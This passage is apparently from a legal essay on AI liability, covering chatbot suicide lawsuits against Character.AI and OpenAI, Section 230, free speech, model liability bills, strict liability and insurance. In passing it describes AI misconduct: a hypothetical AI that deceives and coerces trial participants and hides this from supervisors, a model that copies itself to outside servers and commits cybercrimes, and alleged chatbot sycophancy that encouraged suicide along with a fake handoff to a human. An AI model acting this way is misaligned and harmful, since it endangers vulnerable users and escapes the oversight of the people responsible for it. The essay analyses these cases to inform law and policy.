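Courts have split over whether social media platforms, the nearest comparison, are products. In 2023, the judge handling California's coordinated state cases ruled that they were not, but she let the plaintiffs proceed with negligence claims. Federal judges have been more willing to examine individual features. The California ruling does not bind the judge in the ChatGPT cases, but OpenAI has reason to rely on it to argue that ChatGPT is not a product.

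### What the court decided in *Garcia*

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. He had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Character.AI argued that its software was not a tangible good and so could not be the subject of a strict liability claim, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

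On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in central Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks and reporting tools, rather than the ideas it expressed. At this stage of a case, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway made no finding that the app was defective or caused Sewell's death.

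Eric Goldman, in the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His argument goes too far for age checks, which a jury can assess without reading any of the chatbot's messages. But it raises a real problem for the most serious allegation, that the chatbot encouraged the boy to die. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users, is especially hard to classify. It looks like a design choice because it results from training, but a jury can see it only in what the model writes.

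Conway also let Garcia proceed against Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. Fortune (2026) reported that lawyers for Garcia and other families said Character.AI's founders left Google in 2021 after it refused to release their chatbot. Goldman worries that the ruling could make any developer strictly liable for whatever other companies build with its model. A developer that only sells API access could argue that its role was much smaller than the one Garcia attributed to Google.

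Judge Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and later refused to let the defendants appeal before trial. The free-speech group FIRE had supported an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). In January 2026, the companies disclosed settlements on confidential terms in five cases from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. Conway then dismissed *Garcia*, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. Other judges may adopt her reasoning, but they don't have to.

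### The suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them, because the company put continued engagement ahead of his safety. They plead design and warning defects under strict liability and negligence, along with unfair competition. They also bring a wrongful death claim for the family's loss and a survival action, which covers claims Adam could have brought if he had lived.

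OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts going back years (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The referrals may not help OpenAI much, because they also support the parents' allegation that OpenAI's systems detected the danger and let the conversations continue.

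The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas, sued on November 6, 2025. They allege that ChatGPT praised his preparations for suicide and repeatedly asked whether he was "ready", including during a four-hour exchange just before his death. They also say that it displayed a message about handing him over to a human when no human was there, according to McGuireWoods (2025). If they can prove it, the false handoff may be their strongest evidence of a design defect, because the jury could decide that a safety feature failed without judging the ideas in the conversation.

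The Shamblins plead many of the same claims as the Raines but add negligence per se, based on California's criminal laws against manslaughter and against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. They will have to connect a company's design decisions to crimes that legislators defined with human offenders in mind.

These were two of the eight cases that plaintiffs' lawyers asked to coordinate in California. All eight involve GPT-4o. Five concern deaths, and in the other three the plaintiffs survived but say that ChatGPT contributed to delusions or other psychological harm. The plaintiffs all complain about the same features, including persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and sycophancy. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines opposed it. On February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court brought twelve cases together (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*,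 2026). He paused them all until a coordinating judge took over, so the Raines had to wait even though they had sued first.

Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the group of suits. In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told him that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. By December 1, there were 33. Schulman has appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, but there appear to be no rulings on whether ChatGPT is a product, no trial dates and no settlements with OpenAI. The families' accounts of the conversations remain allegations.

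A related case in federal court concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause it while the state cases continued, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported. Courthouse News quotes him as finding "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve the federal case. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

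*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that people present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting filed thirty more complaints in San Francisco's federal court on September 2. On October 14, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. A state can sue a company for deceiving consumers without establishing that a chatbot is a product, so these cases could succeed even if the families' strict liability claims fail.

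### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from many lawsuits over what other people post, because it bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This protects a forum when a user defames a neighbour, but a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not cover AI-generated content, though his remark was not a ruling.

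A developer could argue that its model only rearranges other people's writing or follows the user's instructions. That argument might work when a chatbot quotes a web page, but it is much less convincing when the model composes a reply to a teenager about his own plans. Chatbot companies had not yet invoked Section 230 when Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* appeared.

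Courts have also allowed some design claims against services that carry other people's posts. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents blamed a fatal high-speed crash on a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court let them sue because their claim concerned Snap's own design. In November 2025, a California judge again rejected a Section 230 defence in the social media cases and sent three of them to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). Section 230 is unlikely to protect what a chatbot itself writes if it does not protect a platform's own features.

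The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. In *Garcia*, the defendants relied on users' right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Conway agreed that they could assert that right but was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech. Goldman considers this plainly wrong because stringing words together is what speech means. He thinks the real uncertainty is about who is speaking. He also notes that a court in Illinois rejected claims that the game Roblox had addicted its users, partly on First Amendment grounds.

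Goldman is probably right that chatbot output is speech, but the Constitution doesn't protect all speech. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Law that some states criminalise telling someone to commit suicide. Two older cases show that the circumstances matter. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California court dismissed a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. A chatbot that responds to one person's suicide plan is more like Carter than like a song released to the public. But Carter acted deliberately, and a developer can argue that it didn't intend anyone's death.

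Plaintiffs can reduce the risk by focusing on features that would be dangerous regardless of what the chatbot said, such as a broken handoff to a human. Goldman replies that design choices are also expression and that the government cannot require age checks. The Supreme Court later weakened the second argument when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites in June 2025, but it did not decide whether a state could require them for general-purpose chatbots.

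In a lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, a widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan his attack (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Calling ChatGPT a product would not defeat a First Amendment defence, because a state cannot remove constitutional protection by changing a definition.

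### Two bills that would make AI a product

Legislators could settle whether AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would do so nationwide for AI systems generally, not only frontier models. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue developers over unreasonable design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises about the product, or a defective condition that made it unreasonably dangerous. A deployer could be liable like a developer if it substantially changed or deliberately misused the system. A business that used an unmodified chatbot as intended would therefore face much less risk under the bill than the company that built the chatbot.

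The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has written a narrower bill for state legislatures. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* treats a frontier model as a product, even if it is provided as a service, and the developer as its manufacturer. The bill keeps each state's existing claims for manufacturing, design and warning defects but adds factors for courts to consider. These include whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time, how well the developer guarded against misuse, and whether it tested the model thoroughly before release. As under California law, a defendant could not escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

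The developer would cease to be the manufacturer if it proved that someone else changed the model in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the change caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't count as such a change, nor does any change the developer should have known its release would make possible. A company that published a model's weights could therefore remain liable after a stranger trained away the safeguards, since it knows that people do this.

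Deployers and distributors could also be liable for a defective model if their own acts or omissions were a proximate cause of the harm. The bill would void contracts that require them to cover the developer's liability. Its definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses a frontier model, even for themselves. The need to prove causation would protect most users, but a legislature adopting the bill should probably exclude ordinary consumers explicitly.

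The Institute's summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), describes a narrower law than the one the Institute drafted. The summary says that only frontier developers are liable, not startups or university researchers, and that the law covers models trained with 10^26 operations. Under the bill itself, a company can be a frontier developer if it either uses that much computing power or controls a sufficiently capable and dangerous model. A startup that built such a model with less computing power could therefore be covered.

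One of the bill's most useful provisions would require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer failed to produce them, a court could infer that the missing records were unfavourable. This would reduce the incentive not to look for risks, because a developer could no longer benefit from destroying its test results. However, it might still choose tests that were unlikely to find anything.

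### When nobody sells anything

Product liability is hardest to apply when the developer hasn't put the model on the market. The Third Restatement imposes it on companies in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products. That probably includes a company that offers a free chatbot to attract paying customers, just as it would include one that gives out free samples. Open weights are harder to classify because a company may release them to draw developers to its other products, while a university may only want other researchers to study them.

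*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a case about a much simpler algorithm, shows how a defendant might use this requirement. A man whom New Jersey had released before trial was accused of murdering a woman's son, and she sued over the risk-scoring system that the state's judges used when making release decisions. A federal appeals court held that the system was not a product, partly because its creator, a charitable foundation, had not distributed it commercially and partly because it was intangible. The developer of a free research model could make both arguments.

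Developers have an even stronger argument when a thief takes the weights or an internal test goes wrong, as Boone reports happened in the Hugging Face intrusion. Even if the model counts as a product, no sale has taken place. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa's lawsuit against OpenAI includes a separate count about testing autonomous agents.

The Institute's bill partly covers these cases. It treats weak protection of model weights as possible evidence of a defect, and its definition of a deployer includes a company that uses a model for its own purposes. But the bill relies on the existing product liability law of the state that adopts it. If that law requires the defendant to have put the product on the market, a developer could concede that its model is a product and still argue that it never supplied the model to anyone. Hugging Face would have a stronger case suing for negligence.

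## Strict liability, and harms too large for a developer to pay

Product liability usually depends on a sale, but another branch of strict liability covers activities that lawyers call abnormally dangerous or ultrahazardous. A company that blasts rock with dynamite has to pay for the damage even if it took every sensible precaution, and courts have applied the same rule to crop dusting and hazardous waste disposal. If developing a frontier model also counted as abnormally dangerous, the victim of an escaped agent could sue without showing that the test was careless, that the agent was defective or that anybody had bought it.

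Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, proposed this in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), in the same month as the Hugging Face intrusion. Porcaro expects a plaintiff to try the argument soon but doesn't think it is certain to win. A judge would have to start from the general test, because the precedents concern explosives and chemicals.

### Whether frontier development is abnormally dangerous

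American courts use two versions of the test. The Second Restatement of Torts (1977) gives judges six factors to weigh: the degree of risk, the likely size of the harm, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. The Third Restatement has only two requirements, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's teaching materials. The activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

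The plaintiff can most easily show the size of the possible harm, since a model that helped someone build a biological weapon could contribute to thousands of deaths. The degree of risk is harder to establish because experts disagree widely about the probabilities. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, thinks a system meets the standard if it could plausibly cause more than $500 million in damage and nobody knows how to make it safe. A judge who weighs severity together with probability might agree, but she would still need evidence that the danger is more than speculative.

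To win on the reasonable-care factor, a developer would have to claim that careful companies can make frontier models safe, when the industry has said publicly that its safeguards are imperfect. The factor can also hurt plaintiffs. In a 1990 case about a toxic chemical that leaked from a rail car near Chicago, Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so he thought negligence law was adequate. A plaintiff who blames an AI accident on poor security, as California's attorney general does in the Hugging Face case, comes close to conceding that reasonable care could have prevented it.

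Very few companies train models with more than 10^26 operations, and Weil considers it clear that such training is not in common use. However, a court might instead consider the hundreds of millions of people who use the models. The economist Steven Shavell (2024) lists natural gas transmission among the dangerous activities that escape strict liability because they are common, although few people operate pipelines. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous capabilities will spread to more developers, which will weaken the plaintiff's argument over time. Shavell would abolish the requirement that an activity be uncommon. He argues that it exempts common activities from strict liability however dangerous they are, and that it seems to have been invented for the first Restatement.

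The location factor makes little sense for a model that people reach over the internet. Perhaps the nearest equivalent to blasting in a desert is testing a model on computers with no outside connection. Value to the community matters more, and it favours developers in states that follow the Second Restatement, though the Third Restatement does not list it as a factor.

Even a plaintiff who passed the test could claim only for some kinds of harm. Porcaro notes that the doctrine traditionally covers injuries and property damage, so it could exclude many data breaches. The Second Restatement also confines strict liability to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a court treated frontier models as abnormally dangerous because they could help someone make weapons, the family of a user who died after bad medical advice from a model would still have to prove negligence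 or a defect.

Ramakrishnan raises the further difficulty that courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things strictly liable under this doctrine, reasoning in gun cases that the danger comes from misuse and not from the sale. But the Washington Court of Appeals did hold a seller strictly liable in *Schuck v. Beck* (2021). Tom Reinland had bought the contents of a junkyard and hired a recycler to sell the scrap metal. The load included a sealed tank of chlorine, which Reinland said he had never seen. When a scrapyard's shearing machine cut the tank open, the gas killed one worker and allegedly injured another, Felix Schuck. The court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against Reinland but held him strictly liable to Schuck. It admitted that the question was difficult and that the state's supreme court might disagree.

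The chlorine escaped accidentally, so the case would help the victim of a malfunctioning model more than the victim of a criminal who used one. Most courts would probably be reluctant to extend the doctrine to either kind of harm, but a legislature could do so by statute.

### How much risk to take on

Weil gives two main reasons for preferring strict liability. One is that victims would no longer have to prove carelessness. The other concerns activity levels, meaning how much of a risky activity a company undertakes rather than how carefully it does so.

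Suppose a developer has taken every precaution a court would demand and is deciding whether to run another thousand unsupervised agents overnight. It expects to earn $3 million from them and to cause $5 million of harm to outsiders. Because it was careful, it would owe nothing under negligence law and would run the agents. If strict liability made it pay for the harm, it would face an expected loss of $2 million and would not run them.

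Ramakrishnan illustrates the same point with a truck driver who takes a longer, prettier route to the grocery store, exposing more pedestrians to danger. Few judges would let a jury call that negligent. But he thinks the comparison with AI fails, because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving but does not similarly tolerate releasing a dangerous model, which a court can treat as negligent in itself. His answer is convincing for the decision to release a model, but less so for the extra thousand agents, because a court is unlikely to review every decision about how heavily a company uses a model it was entitled to build.

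Strict liability could also encourage safety research. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues that reasonable care requires developers only to follow established practices, so a company gains little by inventing better ones. If it had to pay for all the harm it caused, any invention that reduced the harm would save it money. Weil adds that courts would find strict liability easier to apply, since they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

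In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, Zachary Henderson (2026) objects to applying strict liability to all AI. An AI-enabled treadmill is much less dangerous than a demolition robot, and he sees no theory of tort law that would justify one system for injuries by AI and another for everything else. He would leave most cases to existing law and have legislators write specific rules for activities that could cause a catastrophe. The treadmill example is a weak objection to Weil's proposal, which concerns frontier systems and the harms that arise from their inherent dangers.

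### Benefits that go to other people

A more serious objection is that a developer doesn't receive all the value its models create. Imagine a diagnostic chatbot that earns its developer $100 million a year and is worth $900 million more to patients than they pay for it. Its plausible but wrong diagnoses cause $200 million of harm, so on balance it does $800 million of good. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $100 million and shut the chatbot down, unless it could charge patients more.

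One response is that a business that can't pay for its damage should close. An English judge said roughly this in 1880 about a steam-powered traction engine whose sparks had set fire to a haystack. Ramakrishnan answers that liability also affects what a company builds and whom it serves. A developer might switch to selling only to businesses because some consumer users will be mentally ill. He also thinks liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market.

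Strict liability may have a larger effect on individual answers. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a lawyer researching AI liability asks a chatbot how it would respond to a depressed person. Their discussion covers the height of nearby bridges, and the lawyer later uses that information to kill himself. Strict liability would discourage the developer from letting the chatbot answer such questions. In another example, a university carelessly retrains a copy of a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would make the developer pay for a resulting misdiagnosis if the developer had no reason to distrust the university.

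Weil would deal with outside benefits through grants, tax credits and prizes, which he considers better targeted than letting developers leave the costs of accidents to their victims. But a general subsidy doesn't change a developer's reason to refuse a particular request. Suppose a programmer asks for code that is probably for a security test but might be for an attack. A developer that provides it still loses money if the programmer turns out to be a criminal, and gains almost nothing if he isn't, even if it has a large research grant. To correct this, the government would have to reward useful answers to risky questions, which Ramakrishnan thinks it is unlikely to do and might do badly.

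He considers limiting strict liability to dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, but it is hard to say which capabilities count as dangerous. An agent that can attack a power grid unaided probably qualifies. A model that finds flaws in complicated software is a less clear case, and defenders also need that ability. The Future of Life Institute has tried to avoid this problem by basing liability on how much harm occurs.

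### A bill for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill for state legislatures. It declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be abnormally dangerous, so a court would not need to apply either Restatement. It makes the developer strictly liable if a model causes at least one of the following:

- 100 deaths
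- substantial injury or illness to 500 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of other systems on which a state's security, economy, health or safety depends

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains that victims can't be expected to prove negligence or a defect when only a few companies have access to the evidence. This concern is fair, but it applies equally to a family that has lost one person. Under the bill, victims would not have to prove fault if a disaster killed 100 or more people, but they would if it killed 99 and crossed no other threshold.

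The bill counts all the deaths that one developer's models cause over any 12 months, not just those from a single event, so a hundred separate suicides could meet the threshold if the plaintiffs proved that its chatbots caused them. The first families to sue wouldn't know whether there would be enough other deaths to meet it. The infrastructure threshold has no minimum cost or duration, so a court would have to decide how long a hospital network must be offline before the disruption is "significant".

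The rule for open-weight models is slightly different. A developer that publishes a model's weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm that the model, or any model derived from it, causes within five years. Five years is a long time in AI, and the developer cannot correct the model once people have downloaded it. But unlike the rule for closed models, this one covers only foreseeable harm and has a time limit. The bill should say whether the general rule also applies to open-weight models, because otherwise a plaintiff could use it to avoid both limits.

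Deployers, resellers, cloud companies, toolmakers, universities and ordinary users are exempt from the bill, although they can still be sued under other laws. A business loses the exemption if it is under common control with the developer, so a developer can't avoid liability by using a subsidiary. The Institute justifies the exemption by saying that developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller companies that can't test or fix the models. However, a deployer that disabled a model's safeguards would also be exempt, and the developer would be strictly liable for the resulting catastrophe. The victims could sue the deployer only for negligence or under some other existing law.

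The bill would make it much easier to win a lawsuit after a catastrophe, but it doesn't require developers to hold enough money or insurance to pay the damages. This may not matter much for damage of $1 billion, which the largest developers could afford, but it would matter a great deal for the disasters that most worry the bill's supporters.

### When the harm is greater than the company's value

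Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. The other $9.5 billion falls on victims and taxpayers.

Suppose a precaution costing $400 million would halve the risk. It would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, so society should want the company to take it. But under strict liability, the precaution would reduce the company's expected payment only from $500 million to $250 million. A company that cared only about profit would not spend $400 million to save $250 million.

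Negligence law can give the company a stronger incentive to take the precaution, which is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring it. If reasonable care requires the precaution, a company that takes it owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. The company therefore gains by spending $400 million to avoid an expected payment of $500 million. Ramakrishnan adds that the company's lawyers can use this argument with its executives, whereas under strict liability good safety practices are no defence. But if the company thinks victims won't be able to prove negligence, it has little reason to take the precaution under either rule.

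Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of environmental liability that find strong signs that limited assets make companies less careful. He adds that limited assets may also have the opposite effect, because a company that expects to go bankrupt may spend freely on safety when the money would otherwise go to its victims. But this effect is weak when a disaster is very unlikely, as in the example of the $50 billion company.

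### Punitive damages after a near miss

Weil proposes making the company pay before the catastrophe, while it still has the money. If a model causes a smaller injury in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster the developer risked.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury finds that using such an untrustworthy system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

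The same method could close the gap for the company worth $50 billion. If each of its models leads on average to one such case, an award of $9.5 billion would bring its total expected payment up to $10 billion. But near misses may be rarer. If only one model in four leads to a case, the award must rise to $38 billion. If one in ten does, it must rise to $95 billion, which the company can't pay. In this example, the remedy stops working once fewer than about one model in five leads to a case, because the award needed would exceed the company's value.

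Weil acknowledges that the method works poorly if such warnings are unlikely. Developers could also make the warnings less likely without making catastrophes less likely, for instance by correcting only the kinds of deception that cause small injuries. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he accepts this danger and suggests that the formula give heavy weight to how closely the smaller harm is connected to the larger risk. A developer would then pay most for the failures whose correction would do most to prevent a catastrophe. This refinement is sensible, but the jury would also have to estimate how close that connection is.

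Existing law is another obstacle, because courts normally award punitive damages only against defendants who acted maliciously or recklessly. Weil expects that plaintiffs could rarely prove this about an AI developer. He argues that state courts could drop the requirement or legislatures could change it.

They could not change the constitutional limits. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court struck down a $2 million award to a man who had suffered $4,000 of harm because his new car had been secretly repainted. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. In the clinical trial, Weil's award is 200 times the compensatory damages. A limit of nine times would allow $90 million in total, instead of $2 billion.

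The Court has allowed higher ratios when the defendant's conduct could have done much more harm than it did. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld a $10 million award although actual damages were only $19,000. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case. Nearly all the victims of a trillion-dollar catastrophe would be outside the case, so a court following these decisions would probably reduce an award of the size Weil wants.

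A civil penalty might be safer. Weil has suggested tying such penalties to the risk a system creates, and the money would go to the state instead of the plaintiffs. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but under that rule courts compare the fine with the seriousness of the offence, not with one plaintiff's loss. It is uncertain how a court would apply the rule to a disaster that never happened.

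Someone would still have to estimate the risk. If one expert puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.01%, the award that closes the gap is either $9.5 billion or $95 million. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is true, but a regulator choosing a safety test doesn't always need a precise figure, since a cheap test may be worthwhile at either probability. Under Weil's formula, any error in the estimate changes the award proportionally.

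### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with coverage that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a model only if it found insurance it could afford or raised enough money to cover itself. An insured developer would pay a premium every year instead of facing a small chance of a ruinous payment, and it could lower the premium by being safer.

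Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else will pay for their accidents. This effect is known as moral hazard, and Trout examines when insurers do enough to outweigh it. Insurers can charge careless customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them or pay for safety research. Car insurers in the United States, for example, jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. But insurers have also cut prices to win business and helped their customers avoid liability by hiding information.

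He concludes that insurance can help most with large accidents that injure people who aren't customers. A company whose product hurts its buyers may lose sales, so it already has a reason to improve, but strangers have no such influence. One of his examples is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes, which is close to what happened at OpenAI a year later. He also thinks AI companies spend too little on safety because they are racing for market share and start-up founders are overconfident, and that a well-designed insurance requirement could partly correct this.

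Trout doesn't expect this to happen without government intervention. A company that can't pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one, and ordinary policies typically exclude such risks. He recommends a narrow requirement that the major developers insure against catastrophes through a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. Joint ownership would give them a reason to check on each other. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, because the developer would still bear the risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, although he says it did not fund the research.

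He cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes, and it gives his proposal some support. But insurers have long experience of drilling accidents and almost none of AI catastrophes, so they may find it much harder to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one.

Some insurers are moving away from AI risks. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley asked state regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them. In January 2026, the insurance data company Verisk added optional exclusions for generative AI to the standard liability forms that many American insurers use. These changes mainly affect businesses that use AI, whose general policies may no longer cover a chatbot's mistakes. The withdrawal is partial, since each insurer can choose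 whether to add the exclusions and some sell separate AI cover.

Mark Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off, even if it reduced accidents, if it raised the cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety was worth. This concern applies mainly to everyday injuries, for which people might buy their own insurance more cheaply, and less to a catastrophe that no household could insure against.

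Kyle Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes replacing lawsuits over some kinds of AI with a federal compensation scheme. Officials would pay injured people fixed amounts regardless of fault, as workers' compensation does for injuries on the job. In return, victims would lose their right to sue under state law. He would keep ordinary liability rules for financial and legal AI.

### The nuclear model

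Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the largest possible accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the $60 million of insurance then available for a reactor, added up to $500 million from the government, and capped liability at the total. Today operators carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, although Congress has promised to consider further help for victims.

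The Act guarantees that a substantial sum will be available, which a court judgment against a bankrupt developer would not. But $16 billion is small beside a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the $50 billion company had to buy $16 billion of insurance in addition to risking its own assets, and the premium equaled the expected payout, it would pay an extra $160 million. That would raise its total expected cost from $500 million to $660 million, compared with an expected harm of $10 billion.

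Weil opposes using the Act as a model for AI. He argues that engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely, so regulators can demand it and the public can reasonably bear the small remaining risk. He argues that nobody can write equivalent rules for frontier AI, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. His objection to the cap is sound for a company with more than $16 billion to lose. A smaller developer would go bankrupt before its payments reached the cap, so the compulsory insurance would matter more than the cap.

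The contributions from other reactor owners may be the most useful part of the Act to copy. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal called shared residual liability, under which frontier AI companies would jointly cover losses above a set threshold. If catastrophe insurance became available, it would pay first and the threshold would rise. This would give each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety, but careful companies would also have to help pay for a disaster caused by a rival's carelessness. If the other companies were also worth about $50 billion each, covering $1 trillion would take the entire value of twenty of them.

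*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes making the government the insurer instead. Every developer would have to join and pay a fee based on the risk it creates. In the running example, a $9.5 billion fee would make the company pay for the part of the expected harm that its own assets can't cover. The fee wouldn't depend on a near miss, and the constitutional limits on punitive damages wouldn't apply to it.

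Officials would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, who would have a reason to understate the danger. To encourage honesty, Trout proposes a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and the method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, experts do best by answering truthfully if they expect the others to do the same. But if most of them share a mistaken view of the risk, the method cannot correct it.

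## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users

A developer may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, but more often the person most to blame has no money. Suppose a hacker uses a deployer's app, which runs on a developer's model, to shut down a hospital network. The injured patients prove $100 million in damages, and the jury finds that both companies were careless. It assigns 50% of the responsibility to the hacker, 30% to the developer and 20% to the deployer. The hacker is insolvent, so someone else has to bear $50 million of the loss.

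### Who pays the hacker's share

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The patients collect $30 million from the developer and $20 million from the deployer, and cannot collect the rest. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the full $100 million from either company. The company that pays can then seek contribution, which is reimbursement from the others for their shares. If the developer pays, it recovers $20 million from the deployer and nothing from the hacker, so it bears $80 million. If the deployer pays, it recovers $30 million from the developer and bears $70 million.

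It seems arbitrary for the hacker's share to fall on whichever company the patients happened to pursue. Some states therefore divide an insolvent party's share among the others in proportion to their fault. The developer and deployer were at fault in a ratio of three to two, so the developer takes on $30 million of the hacker's share and the deployer $20 million.

| Rule | Patients collect | Developer bears | Deployer bears |
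|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $50 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| Joint and several, developer pays first | $100 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| Joint and several, deployer pays first | $100 million | $30 million | $70 million |
| Joint and several, hacker's share divided | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million |

Many states mix these rules. In Texas, a defendant generally owes only its own share unless the jury assigns it more than 50% of the responsibility. In California, defendants in a negligence case are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but each owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If $60 million of the patients' damages were economic and $40 million were for pain and suffering, they would collect all $60 million, plus $12 million from the developer and $8 million from the deployer, for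 a total of $80 million.

Several liability also gives both companies a reason to blame the hacker as much as possible. If they persuade the jury to raise the hacker's share from 50% to 80%, the patients' recovery falls from $50 million to $20 million. The Third Restatement recommends an exception under which a defendant that failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is also responsible for the wrongdoer's share. This would keep a company from reducing its own liability by blaming someone whose crime it should have prevented.

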